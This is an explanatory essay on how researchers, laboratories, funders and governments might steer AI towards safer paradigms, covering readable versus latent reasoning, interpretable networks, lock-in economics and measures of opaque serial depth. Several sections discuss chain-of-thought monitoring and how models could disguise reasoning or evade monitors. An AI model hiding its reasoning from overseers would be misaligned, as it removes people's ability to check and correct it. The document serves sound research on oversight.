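# How safety-motivated researchers, laboratories, funders and governments can influence which AI paradigm prevails

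## AI paradigms, the actors who want safer ones, and how to test for influence

An AI paradigm is a combination of architecture, training method and manner of reasoning that many developers share. In 2026 most leading systems belong to one family of very large neural networks that learn from huge collections of text and write out their reasoning before they answer. Some people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI want the field to build systems that are easier to understand, check and correct, or at least to keep the features that make today's systems easier to check. A few of them design AI systems, while others run laboratories, give out grants or write laws. How much they can influence which paradigm prevails is partly a technical question and partly a historical one.

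### How current systems work

A neural network consists of simple processing units in layers. Each unit combines numbers from the layer before and passes on a result. Every connection has a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects another. An algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets these weights (also called parameters) during training. It compares the network's output with the desired output and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, most of the best general-purpose models now share one arrangement of layers, the transformer. Its distinctive "attention" mechanism calculates how much each part of the input matters for interpreting the rest.

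Training has two main stages. In pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network. For text, the network usually predicts the next piece over and over. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the network, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check in mathematics or code, and penalises the others.

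Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb for pretraining a transformer is 6 × parameters × tokens (pieces of text). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network are split into many "experts", and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. Only the parameters in use count in the formula, so the model can grow without a proportional increase in training compute.

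Designs and abilities also pass from one developer to another. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run or modify them, and the original developer cannot take them back.

It also matters a great deal for safety that a transformer can perform only a limited number of computing steps in a row during a single pass through its layers. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) describes this limit as the model's depth. A model can get around it with a chain of thought, which is text it writes to itself while working out an answer. Each written piece goes back in at the first layer, where it can start another round of computation. A model with 100 layers that writes 1,000 pieces of text can perform up to 100,000 layer-steps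 in sequence, but the sequence has to pass through written text after every 100 steps.

Latent reasoning, often called neuralese, removes that requirement by keeping intermediate results in the network's internal numbers. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) examines two such methods, Coconut and CODI, which feed numbers from the final layer back in as the next input without turning them into a word. Recurrent depth, or the looped transformer, runs the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text, so a model can do more computation without more parameters. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) reports that developers have begun to scale such designs up to general-purpose language models.

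### What counts as a change of paradigm

Thomas Kuhn popularized the word "paradigm", using it for the theories, tools and standards within which scientists do their ordinary work. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) finds that "model-types", such as deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks) or decision trees, play a similar role, though they are not theories. Researchers committed to a model-type pick problems it might solve, look for solutions within it, and promote the data, chips and software it needs. When enough of them do so, the whole field's resources shift. Google and Facebook built software that made deep learning easier, and hardware firms designed components around its arithmetic, which gave more people reason to use it. Economists call this pattern increasing returns. The standards of success also changed. After a deep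 learning system won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest, researchers paid more attention to comparisons that used plentiful data and computing power, where deep learning does best.

These categories are broad. A transformer that reasons in English and one that reasons in internal numbers are both deep learning, so switching between them would not change the model type. But it would be a large change for anyone supervising the system, which is a good reason to treat the manner of reasoning as part of a paradigm.

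Most safety research takes place within the existing paradigm. A better program for scanning chains of thought, or a new test for deception, may be very useful, but it does not change the systems themselves. The paradigm changes only when many developers change the architecture, the training method or the way their systems reason. Preventing such a change also counts as influence, since some safety-motivated actors mainly want to keep the current paradigm. Some cases are borderline, such as a training technique that begins as one team's experiment and becomes part of the paradigm once most developers rely on it.

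### Three live contests

An AI system is aligned if it uses its capabilities in line with human intentions. In each of three current contests between AI paradigms, some researchers think one paradigm would be easier to align, and others disagree.

The most heated debate is over readable versus latent reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, argue that on hard enough tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that people can by default understand this text. An automatic monitor can then search it for signs of intended misbehaviour. They concede that the text is an incomplete record and that future models may learn to disguise their reasoning, but a latent reasoner might put none of its reasoning into words. Others doubt that latent reasoning would make monitoring so much harder. Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied small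 latent reasoning models and, for most of the arithmetic problems the models solved, recovered the expected reasoning from their internal numbers. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) reports that latent reasoning is not necessarily harder to monitor, though much depends on the task and the monitor.

This became a practical dispute in September 2026, after The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* described a technique that improved OpenAI's Astra model but left less of its reasoning visible. The technique, as Hashim relates, was reportedly recurrent depth. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. (Researchers speak of opaque serial depth, a measure of how many steps in a row a model can compute before something readable must appear.)

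Opaque networks also compete with designs built to be interpretable. Ordinary training produces networks that work without anyone knowing quite how, and researchers try to reconstruct the mechanism afterwards. Korbak and colleagues see promise in that effort but think it needs further breakthroughs before overseers can rely on it. The alternative is to restrict the design in advance so that its parts have meanings a person can read, as the branches of a small decision tree do. Supporters argue that an overseer who can read the mechanism need not guess at a system's aims from its behaviour. Sceptics answer that the restrictions reduce capability too much, or that better tools will make ordinary networks interpretable anyway. Dotan and Milli point out that deep learning typically fares better in comparisons of predictive accuracy than in comparisons of interpretability. A field that ranks its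 methods by accuracy therefore favours deep learning.

General agents are systems that pursue a wide range of goals using software tools, with little human oversight. Some researchers would prefer systems with restricted aims, or with formal guarantees, meaning mathematical proofs that behaviour stays within a written specification. They argue that a narrow task leaves less room for unwanted goals, and that a proof covers situations no tester tried. The AI Objectives Institute, a non-profit research laboratory, set out to build a prototype of one such design, the Open Agency Architecture. It connects bounded, verified components, some human and some artificial, with human oversight at the points of connection. Critics reply that a large enough collection of bounded services may still behave like an agent, and that developers of general agents will outcompete everyone else.

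### The actors and their channels

Someone has to push for the safer of two AI designs when choosing it means that a developer gives up capability, money or time. This loss is the performance penalty. A safety-motivated actor is a person or organization that makes a technical, funding or legal choice at least partly to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. These actors fall into four main groups.

Researchers choose what to study and whom to work for. Funders such as charitable foundations pay for work that companies neglect. Governments also fund such work, and they can compel laboratories to act. Only the laboratories, the organisations that train leading models, make the final decision about a leading model's design, so the other actors have to influence it by changing what is possible, affordable, respectable or lawful for a laboratory.

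| Channel | Who mainly holds it | How it could affect the paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| Research agendas | Researchers | Results make a safer design workable, or expose a fault in a popular one |
| Careers | Researchers, funders | Skilled people move towards one design and away from another |
| Architecture decisions | Laboratories | A developer adopts or refuses a design for its own models |
| Industry norms | Laboratories, researchers | Developers come to expect certain restraints of one another |
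| Publication and open releases | Laboratories, researchers | Others copy a design or build on it |
| Grants | Funders, governments | Money supports designs that have no customers yet |
| Computing power | Laboratories, funders, governments | Outsiders can test an alternative at a convincing size |
| Regulation | Governments | Law requires, forbids or burdens particular designs, or restricts chips |

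The groups overlap. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to the statement, each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. A laboratory that alone accepts lower performance in exchange for a safer design is in much the same position, although the statement addresses only speed, not design.

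### Four questions for every channel

There is a lot of activity in these channels. One can ask four questions about each channel to find out whether any of this activity has influenced which paradigm prevails.

1. Did the actor act for safety reasons? The chain of thought spread because it made models more capable, and the benefit for monitoring came along with it. A safer paradigm can win, in other words, without any safety-motivated actor having lifted a finger.

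2. Did a technical choice change? A statement or a research programme passes only if some developer built something differently as a result. Pachocki is among the co-authors of the 2025 appeal by Korbak and colleagues, which suggests that developers consider whether to proceed with an architecture that lacks a readable chain of thought. A year later Pachocki did not deny that Astra used recurrence, and defended the model as still open to monitoring. Perhaps the appeal limited how far OpenAI went. Perhaps it made no difference, and public statements cannot settle which.

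3. Would it have happened anyway? Counterfactual influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the actor's choice. Plastic billiard balls replaced ivory ones, to the benefit of elephants. But plastic was also far cheaper, and manufacturers would very probably have switched whatever they thought about elephants.

4. Did the change last? A laboratory can keep its reasoning readable in one model and give that up in the next, when a competitor pulls ahead. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers disclose an indicator for each of five conditions on which monitoring depends. One condition is that written reasoning exists and is necessary for complex problems. A run of such disclosures would make backsliding visible.

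### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of evidence answers all four questions. Theory, such as economists' models of competing technologies, can establish the conditions under which a small early push tips a whole field, but not whether AI meets those conditions.

Experiments can measure how a design affects performance and how well observers can monitor it, provided other conditions are held fixed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's results show why that control matters. On one set of logic puzzles, a small model trained with the Coconut method, which uses latent reasoning, scored 98%, against 76% for a version that answered immediately. But when they trained models on identical data that could answer immediately, reason in writing or reason latently, Coconut's advantage over immediate answers vanished. The gain had come from the training, and the latent steps had added nothing. The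 latent steps did matter on arithmetic problems, where they decoded the expected reasoning in 65 to 93% of correct answers. However, the larger of their two base models had only about a billion parameters, and both latent-reasoning methods learn from worked solutions that people can read. The results are therefore weak evidence about much larger models that develop their own latent reasoning through reinforcement learning. Experiments also can't establish that any laboratory will adopt the design that performs best.

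Case histories follow a decision from motive to outcome, so they are the best source on why an actor did something and what changed. But they lack a control group, and people write up successes more readily than failures. Secrecy also leaves gaps in them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers have limited knowledge of how companies develop most advanced models.

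Programme and spending records show where money and people went, but not what they changed. Similarly, academics may report in surveys that they lack computing power, but this does not show what they would have built with more. Usage data, such as download counts for open-weight models, are closer to behaviour because they record what people choose to use, but download counts do not show why people chose a model or whether the download led to anything.

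Natural experiments come closest to showing whether something would have happened anyway. When an outside event, such as a ban on exporting certain chips, affects some developers but not others, an analyst can compare the designs that the two groups go on to produce. But the groups usually differ in other ways, and the government may have imposed the ban for reasons that had little to do with safe design. A law's reach is simpler to measure, because an analyst can compare its thresholds with data on real models and count how many it covers. But finding out whether the law led any developer to change an architecture requires evidence from inside the companies.

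## What theory says about when a small actor can change which technology wins

The hope of steering AI towards a safer paradigm rests on two bodies of theory. People who study catastrophic risk have argued for speeding up some technologies and slowing down others. Economists have studied how a technology that gets an early lead can become very hard to displace, and their models give some idea of how much effort a small actor would need to change the outcome, and when.

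### Differential technological development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a ban probably won't stop someone from developing a technology that is feasible and has large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but with some technologies a single breach could be fatal. People can still influence how fast each technology develops, and perhaps the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom therefore proposed slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from other technologies, a strategy known as differential technological development. For example, a vaccine does far more good if it arrives before the engineered virus it protects against.

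Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, adapted the idea for research funders and regulators, using low-emission energy as their model case. Their summary, *Differential technology development preprint on the concept*, distinguishes three kinds of technology that can reduce the risk from a dangerous one. Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. Defensive technologies protect people from it without changing it. Substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk. A training method that keeps a model's written reasoning honest would be a safety technology, while a new AI paradigm would be a substitute. Substitutes have the hardest task because they must displace something people already use. Sandbrink and colleagues find that their approach can still be useful late in a harmful technology's spread. This seems more plausible for a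 safeguard that developers can add to existing systems than for a substitute.

It is often hard to tell which technologies are the safe ones. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, notes that Bostrom's 2002 paper listed superintelligence among the technologies worth hurrying, because it could help to control the dangers of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would now count such work as differential development. Many analysts argued that Ronald Reagan's missile shield, though it sounded defensive, would make an American first strike more likely. Well-informed people often disagree about which technologies are safe, even when each side finds the answer obvious. Funders already use the concept of differential development to choose projects, so Nielsen wants independent evaluators with varied backgrounds to review such judgements regularly. This advice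 applies to AI paradigms, since researchers disagree about which of them would be easier to align, and a funder who successfully promotes the wrong one could do lasting damage.

Steering may also work only for a limited time. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* discusses Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", which holds that unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that technology can provide. If so, steering can only delay a powerful but opaque kind of AI. Delay may be enough, because the technology that arrives first attracts investment and can shape standards, public attitudes and the law. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives another reason to value delay. Its model can allow for a harmful technology that people may be able to make safe, though this gets harder as the technology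 spreads. Going slowly then gives people time to learn about the harms and fix them before it spreads widely.

### How one technology shuts out another

W. Brian Arthur's model of competing technologies shows how an early lead can become permanent. Arthur described it in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and published it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. In the model, two new technologies compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, pick whichever technology is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer technology A and half prefer B, but each adoption makes a technology more valuable to everyone who comes later. For instance, users may learn how to improve it, or it may work better when others have it too. The encyclopedia article *Path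 Dependence* gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a track gauge that connecting railways also use.

At first each group chooses the technology it prefers, and the lead changes with the order in which people happen to arrive. Suppose A's supporters value A *p* points more than B, and each past adopter adds *r* points to a technology's value. Once B is more than *p*/*r* adopters ahead, even A's supporters choose B. Every later adopter does the same, so B's lead can only grow. Economists call this lock-in, and it can happen even if B is the worse technology. If adoption instead makes a technology less attractive, as when building dams uses up the best sites, the two technologies share the market and early accidents have no lasting effect.

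Nuclear power may be a real case of an inferior technology winning. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the dominance of light-water reactors largely to early adoption and heavy development, although experts consider other designs better. Simulations in Cowan's thesis, *Backing the Wrong Horse*, suggest that stronger learning effects bring lock-in sooner and make an inferior winner more likely. Other economists doubt that people often stay stuck with a technology they know to be inferior, because anyone who would profit from a switch has a reason to organise one.

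### A worked example

Suppose every developer values a rival AI design 10 points more than a safer one, and each past adopter of a design adds 0.5 points to its value. (The numbers are invented, though experimenters can measure performance penalties for real designs.) Then:

rival's lead in points = 10 + 0.5 × (rival's adopters − safer design's adopters)

The rival leads the safer design by 12 points when it has 4 more adopters, and by 30 points when it has 40 more. If a funder offers 11 points to anyone who chooses the safer design, the first developer will accept. Once the rival is 4 adopters ahead, the same offer is too small to persuade anyone.

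Each developer who accepts cuts the rival's lead by half a point, so the funder can pay the next one slightly less. The table shows the cost of paying each new developer just enough to make up the difference until the designs are level.

| Rival's extra adopters at the start | Rival's lead | Developers the funder must pay | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points | 20 | 105 points |
| 4 | 12 points | 24 | 150 points |
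| 40 | 30 points | 60 | 915 points |

The lead triples from the top row to the bottom row, but the cost rises almost ninefold. The cost grows roughly with the square of the lead because a funder who starts later has to pay more developers and pay each of them more.

Real developers disagree about designs, as Arthur's adopters do. Suppose half of them value the safer design 10 points more, and the other half value the rival 10 points more. The contest now stays open until one design is about 20 adopters ahead. If adopters arrive in random order, the safer design's chance of winning is the number of adopters separating it from defeat, divided by the 40 between defeat and victory. From a level start, this is 20/40, or 50%. Ten extra adopters at the outset raise it to 30/40, or 75%. But if the rival is already 40 ahead, ten extra adopters still leave it 30 ahead, so everyone continues to choose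 the rival and the funder's spending doesn't change the outcome.

### Subsidies, norms and bans

Arthur draws much the same lesson for governments. After lock-in, small subsidies to the excluded technology have no effect, while large ones can make it replace the former winner across the whole market. A government that knows which technology it wants should therefore support it from the outset. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, which funds work on formal guarantees, is roughly an attempt to do this. But people know least about how good each technology will become at the outset, and exploring many unpopular ones is expensive.

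A norm can work by changing what developers expect others to adopt. When a technology's value depends on how many people will use it later, a widespread belief that it will win can make it win, even if the belief had little basis. In the first version of the example, a credible promise by 20 future adopters would add 10 points to the safer design's value and cancel the rival's initial lead at almost no cost. Once the rival is 40 adopters ahead, cancelling its lead would take 60 such promises. Expectations can also protect the leader, because developers who expect it to win have one more reason to adopt it. A norm that depends on developers trusting each other to follow it could collapse quickly after one prominent developer breaks it.

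A complete ban removes the rival however far ahead it is. But the developers who comply give up 10 points at the start and 30 later, so they have more and more reason to evade the ban or lobby against it. Nielsen thinks Bostrom underrates partial bans, and suggests that opposition to nuclear power stopped or delayed some reactor types by making them too expensive to develop, without directly outlawing them. In the example, a rule that burdens the rival by 11 points changes the first developer's choice, but is too weak to change a developer's choice four adopters later. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible facilities, few people want it, or a single authority decides. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap to develop, easy to spread and in high demand. Frontier AI training needs conspicuous data centres, but running a model's layers in a loop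 is a software change that is invisible from outside. A law could therefore limit the amount of computing more easily than the choice of design.

Arthur's model leaves out much that matters in AI. It assumes many small adopters who each choose once and never act strategically, whereas a few laboratories lead AI, watch one another closely and choose again with each new model. One laboratory's decision might therefore affect the field much more than one adopter's choice does in Arthur's model. Repeated choices also give a losing design more chances to return, unless the chips, software and skills built up around the winner prevent it. Two designs can also coexist if the benefits of wider adoption level off.

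### Would the safer technology have won anyway?

Sceptics think the strategy overestimates how much anyone can steer technology. They argue that a harmful technology is usually widespread because it is useful, and that a deliberately developed substitute is usually a little less competitive. They would rather reduce the harm directly, add safeguards or regulate the technology. Their main comparison is climate policy. Nuclear fission produces low-emission power, but nobody developed it to prevent climate change. Solar power is the best example of a deliberate substitute, yet it still supplies only a small part of the world's total energy (its share of electricity is much larger). Technological progress and commercial incentives might have made solar cheap without subsidies, so the sceptics assume, until someone proves otherwise, that subsidies made little difference.

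The history of solar power is a fairly strong reply. Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity when it was far too expensive to compete. According to Energy Transition's *How Germany helped bring down the cost of PV* (2016), Germany paid close to 50 cents per kilowatt-hour for power from panels installed before 2009, against 10 cents for power from new ones. These payments totaled about 10 billion euros a year. Guaranteed demand gave manufacturers a reason to expand, and expansion lowered costs. Sandberg reports that the price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with every doubling of cumulative shipments. At that rate, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, cut the price by almost nine-tenths.

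*Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) broke the cost of a solar panel into its components and calculated how much each contributed to the decline. MIT News reported that policies that stimulated market growth accounted for about 60% of the decline. Research and development produced about 70% of it in the earlier period, according to Trancik, but between 2001 and 2012 research and larger factories contributed about 40% each. This suggests paying for research on a safer AI design first and creating demand for it later.

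This breakdown does not fully answer the sceptics, because private buyers or another government might have created the demand if Germany had not. *Demanding Innovation* (Gerarden, 2018) comes closer by modelling how competing manufacturers respond to subsidies. The model separates the extra panels people buy at existing costs from the innovation that subsidies encourage. This work and the timing of the German payments make it hard to believe that subsidies changed little.

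The German solar case does not show that a small actor could have done the same. Solar power took more than half a century to reach a substantial market share (Dugoua and Noailly 2026), and electricity customers in a rich country paid much of the cost. *How Cost-Effective Were Subsidies for Solar Energy in Germany?* (2025) finds that upfront support would have been more efficient, because property owners heavily discounted payments spread over future years. Solar also had advantages that a safer AI design may lack. Its German supporters hoped to build a national industry as well as protect the climate. Appliances also run equally well on electricity from solar panels or from coal, whereas a safer AI system would be a worse product if it were less capable.

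### What each channel should show

If increasing returns are strong in AI, early choices should have lasting effects on the field. But if developers readily switch to whichever design currently performs best, the effects of early efforts to promote a design should fade, and the sceptics will be mostly right. The table applies this reasoning to each channel.

| Channel | What the theory predicts | What would count against it |
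|---|---|---|
| Research agendas | Results change designs when they bring a safer option close to level with its rival | Laboratories adopt a design that is clearly behind because of safety arguments alone |
| Careers | Extra researchers matter most in a small, neglected line of work | Many researchers join such a line early and its disadvantage stays the same |
| Architecture decisions | A laboratory that accepts a large performance penalty alone soon gives up, unless others follow | It keeps the costly design through several generations of models without followers |
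| Industry norms | Restraint lasts while it is cheap and developers trust one another to continue | The norm survives after a leading developer gains an advantage by breaking it |
| Publication and open releases | An early release keeps its users because they build tools and skills around it | Users leave as soon as a slightly better model appears |
| Grants | Small sums matter early, while late ones fund work that ends with the money | A small, late grant leads to wide adoption of a design that was far behind |
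| Computing power | Larger tests help a design whose main problem is that nobody has tried it at scale | Designs spread just as well without such tests |
| Regulation | A rule changes designs only if breaking or avoiding it costs more than giving up the preferred design | Developers change architecture in response to a rule that costs them almost nothing |

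## Experiments on what readable and interpretable designs cost

Researchers can train a safer AI design alongside a less safe version and compare their performance and the computing power they need. The results range from almost no loss of performance to a design that needs up to a thousand times as much computing power. Other experiments measure what developers gain by moving towards reasoning that nobody can read.

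### Networks built to be interpretable

A single unit in an ordinary language model often responds to several unrelated things, so its activity tells an observer little. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tried to discourage this by changing one formula. Elhage and colleagues, in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the function that determines each unit's output with:

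output = input × softmax(input)

Softmax turns the inputs to a group of units into shares that add up to 1, and gives the largest inputs most of the total. Each unit then passes on its input multiplied by its share. Suppose four units receive 4, 0, 0 and 0. The first gets a share of about 0.95 and passes on 3.8. If all four receive 1, each gets a share of 0.25 and passes on 0.25. A signal spread over many units therefore shrinks, which favors representing each concept in a single unit.

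Evaluators who didn't know which model they were looking at found a plausible meaning for about 60% of units in the new models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones. By itself, the new formula made a model perform like one 30–50% smaller, and performance dropped more in larger models. An extra step that rescales the units' outputs restored nearly all of the lost performance. But Elhage and colleagues suspected that the rescaling also let the network bring back faint signals spread over many units. If so, the new design may have made some concepts easier to find only by making others harder to find.

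OpenAI tried a more drastic restriction in November 2025. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues trained small models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each unit had only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest part of the network that could still do a simple task, such as closing quoted text with the matching quotation mark. When sparse and ordinary networks predicted text equally well, these parts were about 16 times smaller in the sparse networks, and the researchers could explain some of them connection by connection.

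The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Part of this difference comes from AI chips, which are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers and gain little when most of the numbers are zero. Better chips or software might reduce it, but few manufacturers will design chips for a kind of network that hardly anyone uses. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep their models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They suggest using sparse models to help explain ordinary ones, which would make sparse models a research tool rather than a replacement.

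If a readable or interpretable design costs almost nothing extra, a convincing research result may be enough to get developers to adopt it. But grants and voluntary norms are unlikely to make a commercial developer accept a hundredfold increase in computing costs.

### Buying readability without a new architecture

Making a model's reasoning readable can also raise the cost of running it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by researchers at OpenAI, finds that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length, and get similar answers with a more informative record of its reasoning. The smaller model uses more computing power in total, so the extra safety makes each answer more expensive.

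Training can also make a model's written reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) adds a training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning carries more information about its answer. This improved monitoring in all three models tested whose reasoning had become harder to monitor after other kinds of training. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models whose reasoning had not become harder to monitor. The method avoids training the model against a monitor, which could teach the model to hide things from that monitor. However, a text can carry a lot of information about an answer without describing how the model reached it. The extra stage may also do little about reasoning that a model never needs to write down.

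Both methods work with existing architectures, so developers can adopt them late.

### What developers gain from recurrent depth

Recurrent depth lets a model do more computation before it writes anything. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters and trained it on 800 billion tokens. It produces each piece of text in five steps:

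1. Two opening layers turn the text so far into internal numbers.
2. The model creates a second set of numbers, the working state, and fills it with random values.
3. Four core layers combine the working state with the numbers from step 1 and produce a new working state.
4. The same four layers repeat step 3 as often as the user chooses. They receive the numbers from step 1 every time, which keeps the process stable.
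5. Two closing layers turn the final working state into probabilities for the next piece of text.

The model has eight layers, but looping the middle four 32 times gives it an effective depth of 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. During training the number of loops varied randomly, averaging 32, so the model learned to work with few loops or many.

Performance on reasoning tests improved with more loops, sometimes dramatically. Simple science questions needed few loops, while school mathematics problems benefited from many. Geiping and colleagues say the gains continue up to a computing load equivalent to 50 billion parameters, a figure that describes the amount of arithmetic rather than the model's ability. The core layers hold about 1.5 billion parameters, and using them 32 times takes as much arithmetic as using 48 billion once. The rest of the model brings the total to about 50 billion. Looping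 therefore saves storage and communication between chips, but not arithmetic. The team could do only one large training run and couldn't test how much of the model's skill came from training data rich in code and mathematics.

Looping also has drawbacks when a model is running. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that every loop adds to the delay before the next piece of text. Standard software also stores separate intermediate results for each loop, so the memory they take up grows with the number of loops. Geiping and colleagues still expect looping to use less memory than very long chains of thought, and their design lets loops share stored results. Even so, the delay gives developers a commercial reason to keep the number of loops small, whatever they think about monitoring.

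Adding loops to a finished model can require only a small add-on. Titus (2026), in *Qwen 4 Is Looped!*, left the weights of a 35-billion-parameter open-weight model unchanged and trained a 22.8-megabyte add-on that loops its middle 16 layers. The model's score on a set of programming problems rose from 48.3% to 66.7%, and it did not fall on any of eight benchmarks. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, the score rose by 3.3 percentage points to 90%, a gain of one problem out of 30, while the model wrote 13.9% fewer tokens. If others can repeat the programming result, a promise by leading laboratories not to loop their models will do little to stop people from looping open models they download.

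### What Coconut gained

Coconut, developed at Meta, takes a different approach to latent reasoning. A normal language model turns the numbers from its final layer into a probability for every possible token and picks one, which loses most of the information in those numbers. Coconut skips this choice and feeds the numbers straight back into the first layer (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024, *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*). One set of numbers can represent several possible next steps, so the model can explore them in parallel, whereas a model that reasons in text commits to one step at a time.

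Coconut did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that require a lot of searching, and it needed fewer steps. According to *Reflections on Neuralese*, a small GPT-2 model reached roughly the same performance with between a third and a tenth as many reasoning tokens. These results call for caution because GPT-2 is an early and very weak language model, and because Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that Coconut's gain on one set of logic puzzles came from the training.

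*Reflections on Neuralese* also argues that performance improves and readability declines for the same reason. The internal numbers are useful only if they carry information that would be lost in conversion to a word, so the usual translation into words must miss whatever makes them useful. This seems right when each step is translated into a single word. But it does not rule out a better translator that uses a whole sentence for each step, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe did recover most of the expected reasoning on arithmetic problems.

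### Measuring how much reasoning can stay hidden

Counting layers is unreliable for comparing such different designs, because engineers disagree about what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes a more exact measure. It describes a network as a circuit of very simple operations, each of which takes at most two numbers. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through this circuit that does not pass through anything readable, such as a written token. If several circuits of reasonable size compute the same thing, the shallowest one counts. Researchers usually can't be certain they have found that circuit, so in practice they calculate an upper limit.

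A tiny network with one input, two layers of four units and one output takes nine steps, counting operations done at the same time as one step. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies its output function (two steps). Each unit in the second layer multiplies four numbers by weights (one step), adds the results in pairs (two steps) and applies its output function (one step). The output needs one step of multiplication and two of addition.

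The same method gives upper limits on depth of 4,490 for the smallest of four Gemma 3 models, which has 1 billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high. Making an ordinary transformer bigger adds far more parallel computation than sequential computation.

Loops change this quickly. At the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, developed a version of the measure with more precise, though fairly permissive, rules about what counts as readable. They give a rough formula for a standard transformer:

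depth = layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ text length + 17)

Width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. Both logarithms are rounded up. For a 96-layer model with a width of 16,384 and a maximum text length of 131,072 tokens, the part in brackets is (4 × 14) + 17 + 17 = 90. If the model loops 48 of its layers, the other 48 still run once.

| Design | Layers run in sequence before readable text | Compared with no loops | Approximate depth |
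|---|---|---|---|
| 96 layers, no loops | 96 | 1 | 8,640 |
| 48 of the layers run twice | 144 | 1.5 times | 12,960 |
| 48 of the layers run 50 times | 2,448 | 25.5 times | 220,320 |
| Coconut-style reasoning for 1,000 steps | 96,000 | 1,000 times | 8,640,000 |

Redwood Research found no open-weight model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000. The model that loops twice is within that range, while the one that loops 50 times is about 13 times beyond it. A rule against all looping would ban both, even though the designs are very different, whereas a limit on depth could allow the first and ban the second. The limit would have to be fairly tight, because depth has grown so slowly that even a doubling would equal years of ordinary scaling.

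Developers can calculate a model's depth before training begins, when the design is still easy to change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' program does this in seconds. It calculated a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model and 11,268 for an ordinary model that uses a similar number of parameters for each token. The mixture-of-experts model also had fewer layers, which probably explains much of the difference. Still, developers adopted mixtures of experts to save computing power, and may have limited hidden reasoning without meaning to.

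Depth measures how much hidden reasoning a model could do in sequence, not how much it does. The results also depend on a judgement about which parts are readable. Redwood Research counts written reasoning as readable even if training has turned it into gibberish, because nobody could predict this from the design, so depth can understate hidden reasoning. The measure can also be too high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, gets a high score because of long sequences of operations that involve very little computation, which Redwood Research considers a flaw in its definition.

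### Readable reasoning may weaken anyway

A developer that refuses to loop its models may still end up with less readable reasoning. On 10 November 2026 OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), a study of how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models affect monitorability. The study used two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can change the form or content of its written reasoning when asked (controllability). A model that is good at either could more easily hide something from an observer.

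Models that predicted text better after pretraining were also better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architectural changes also increased this ability. Reinforcement learning and model-written training data could increase controllability. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. This conclusion is more credible because OpenAI had a commercial interest in a more reassuring one, especially after the criticism of its use of recurrent depth in Astra.

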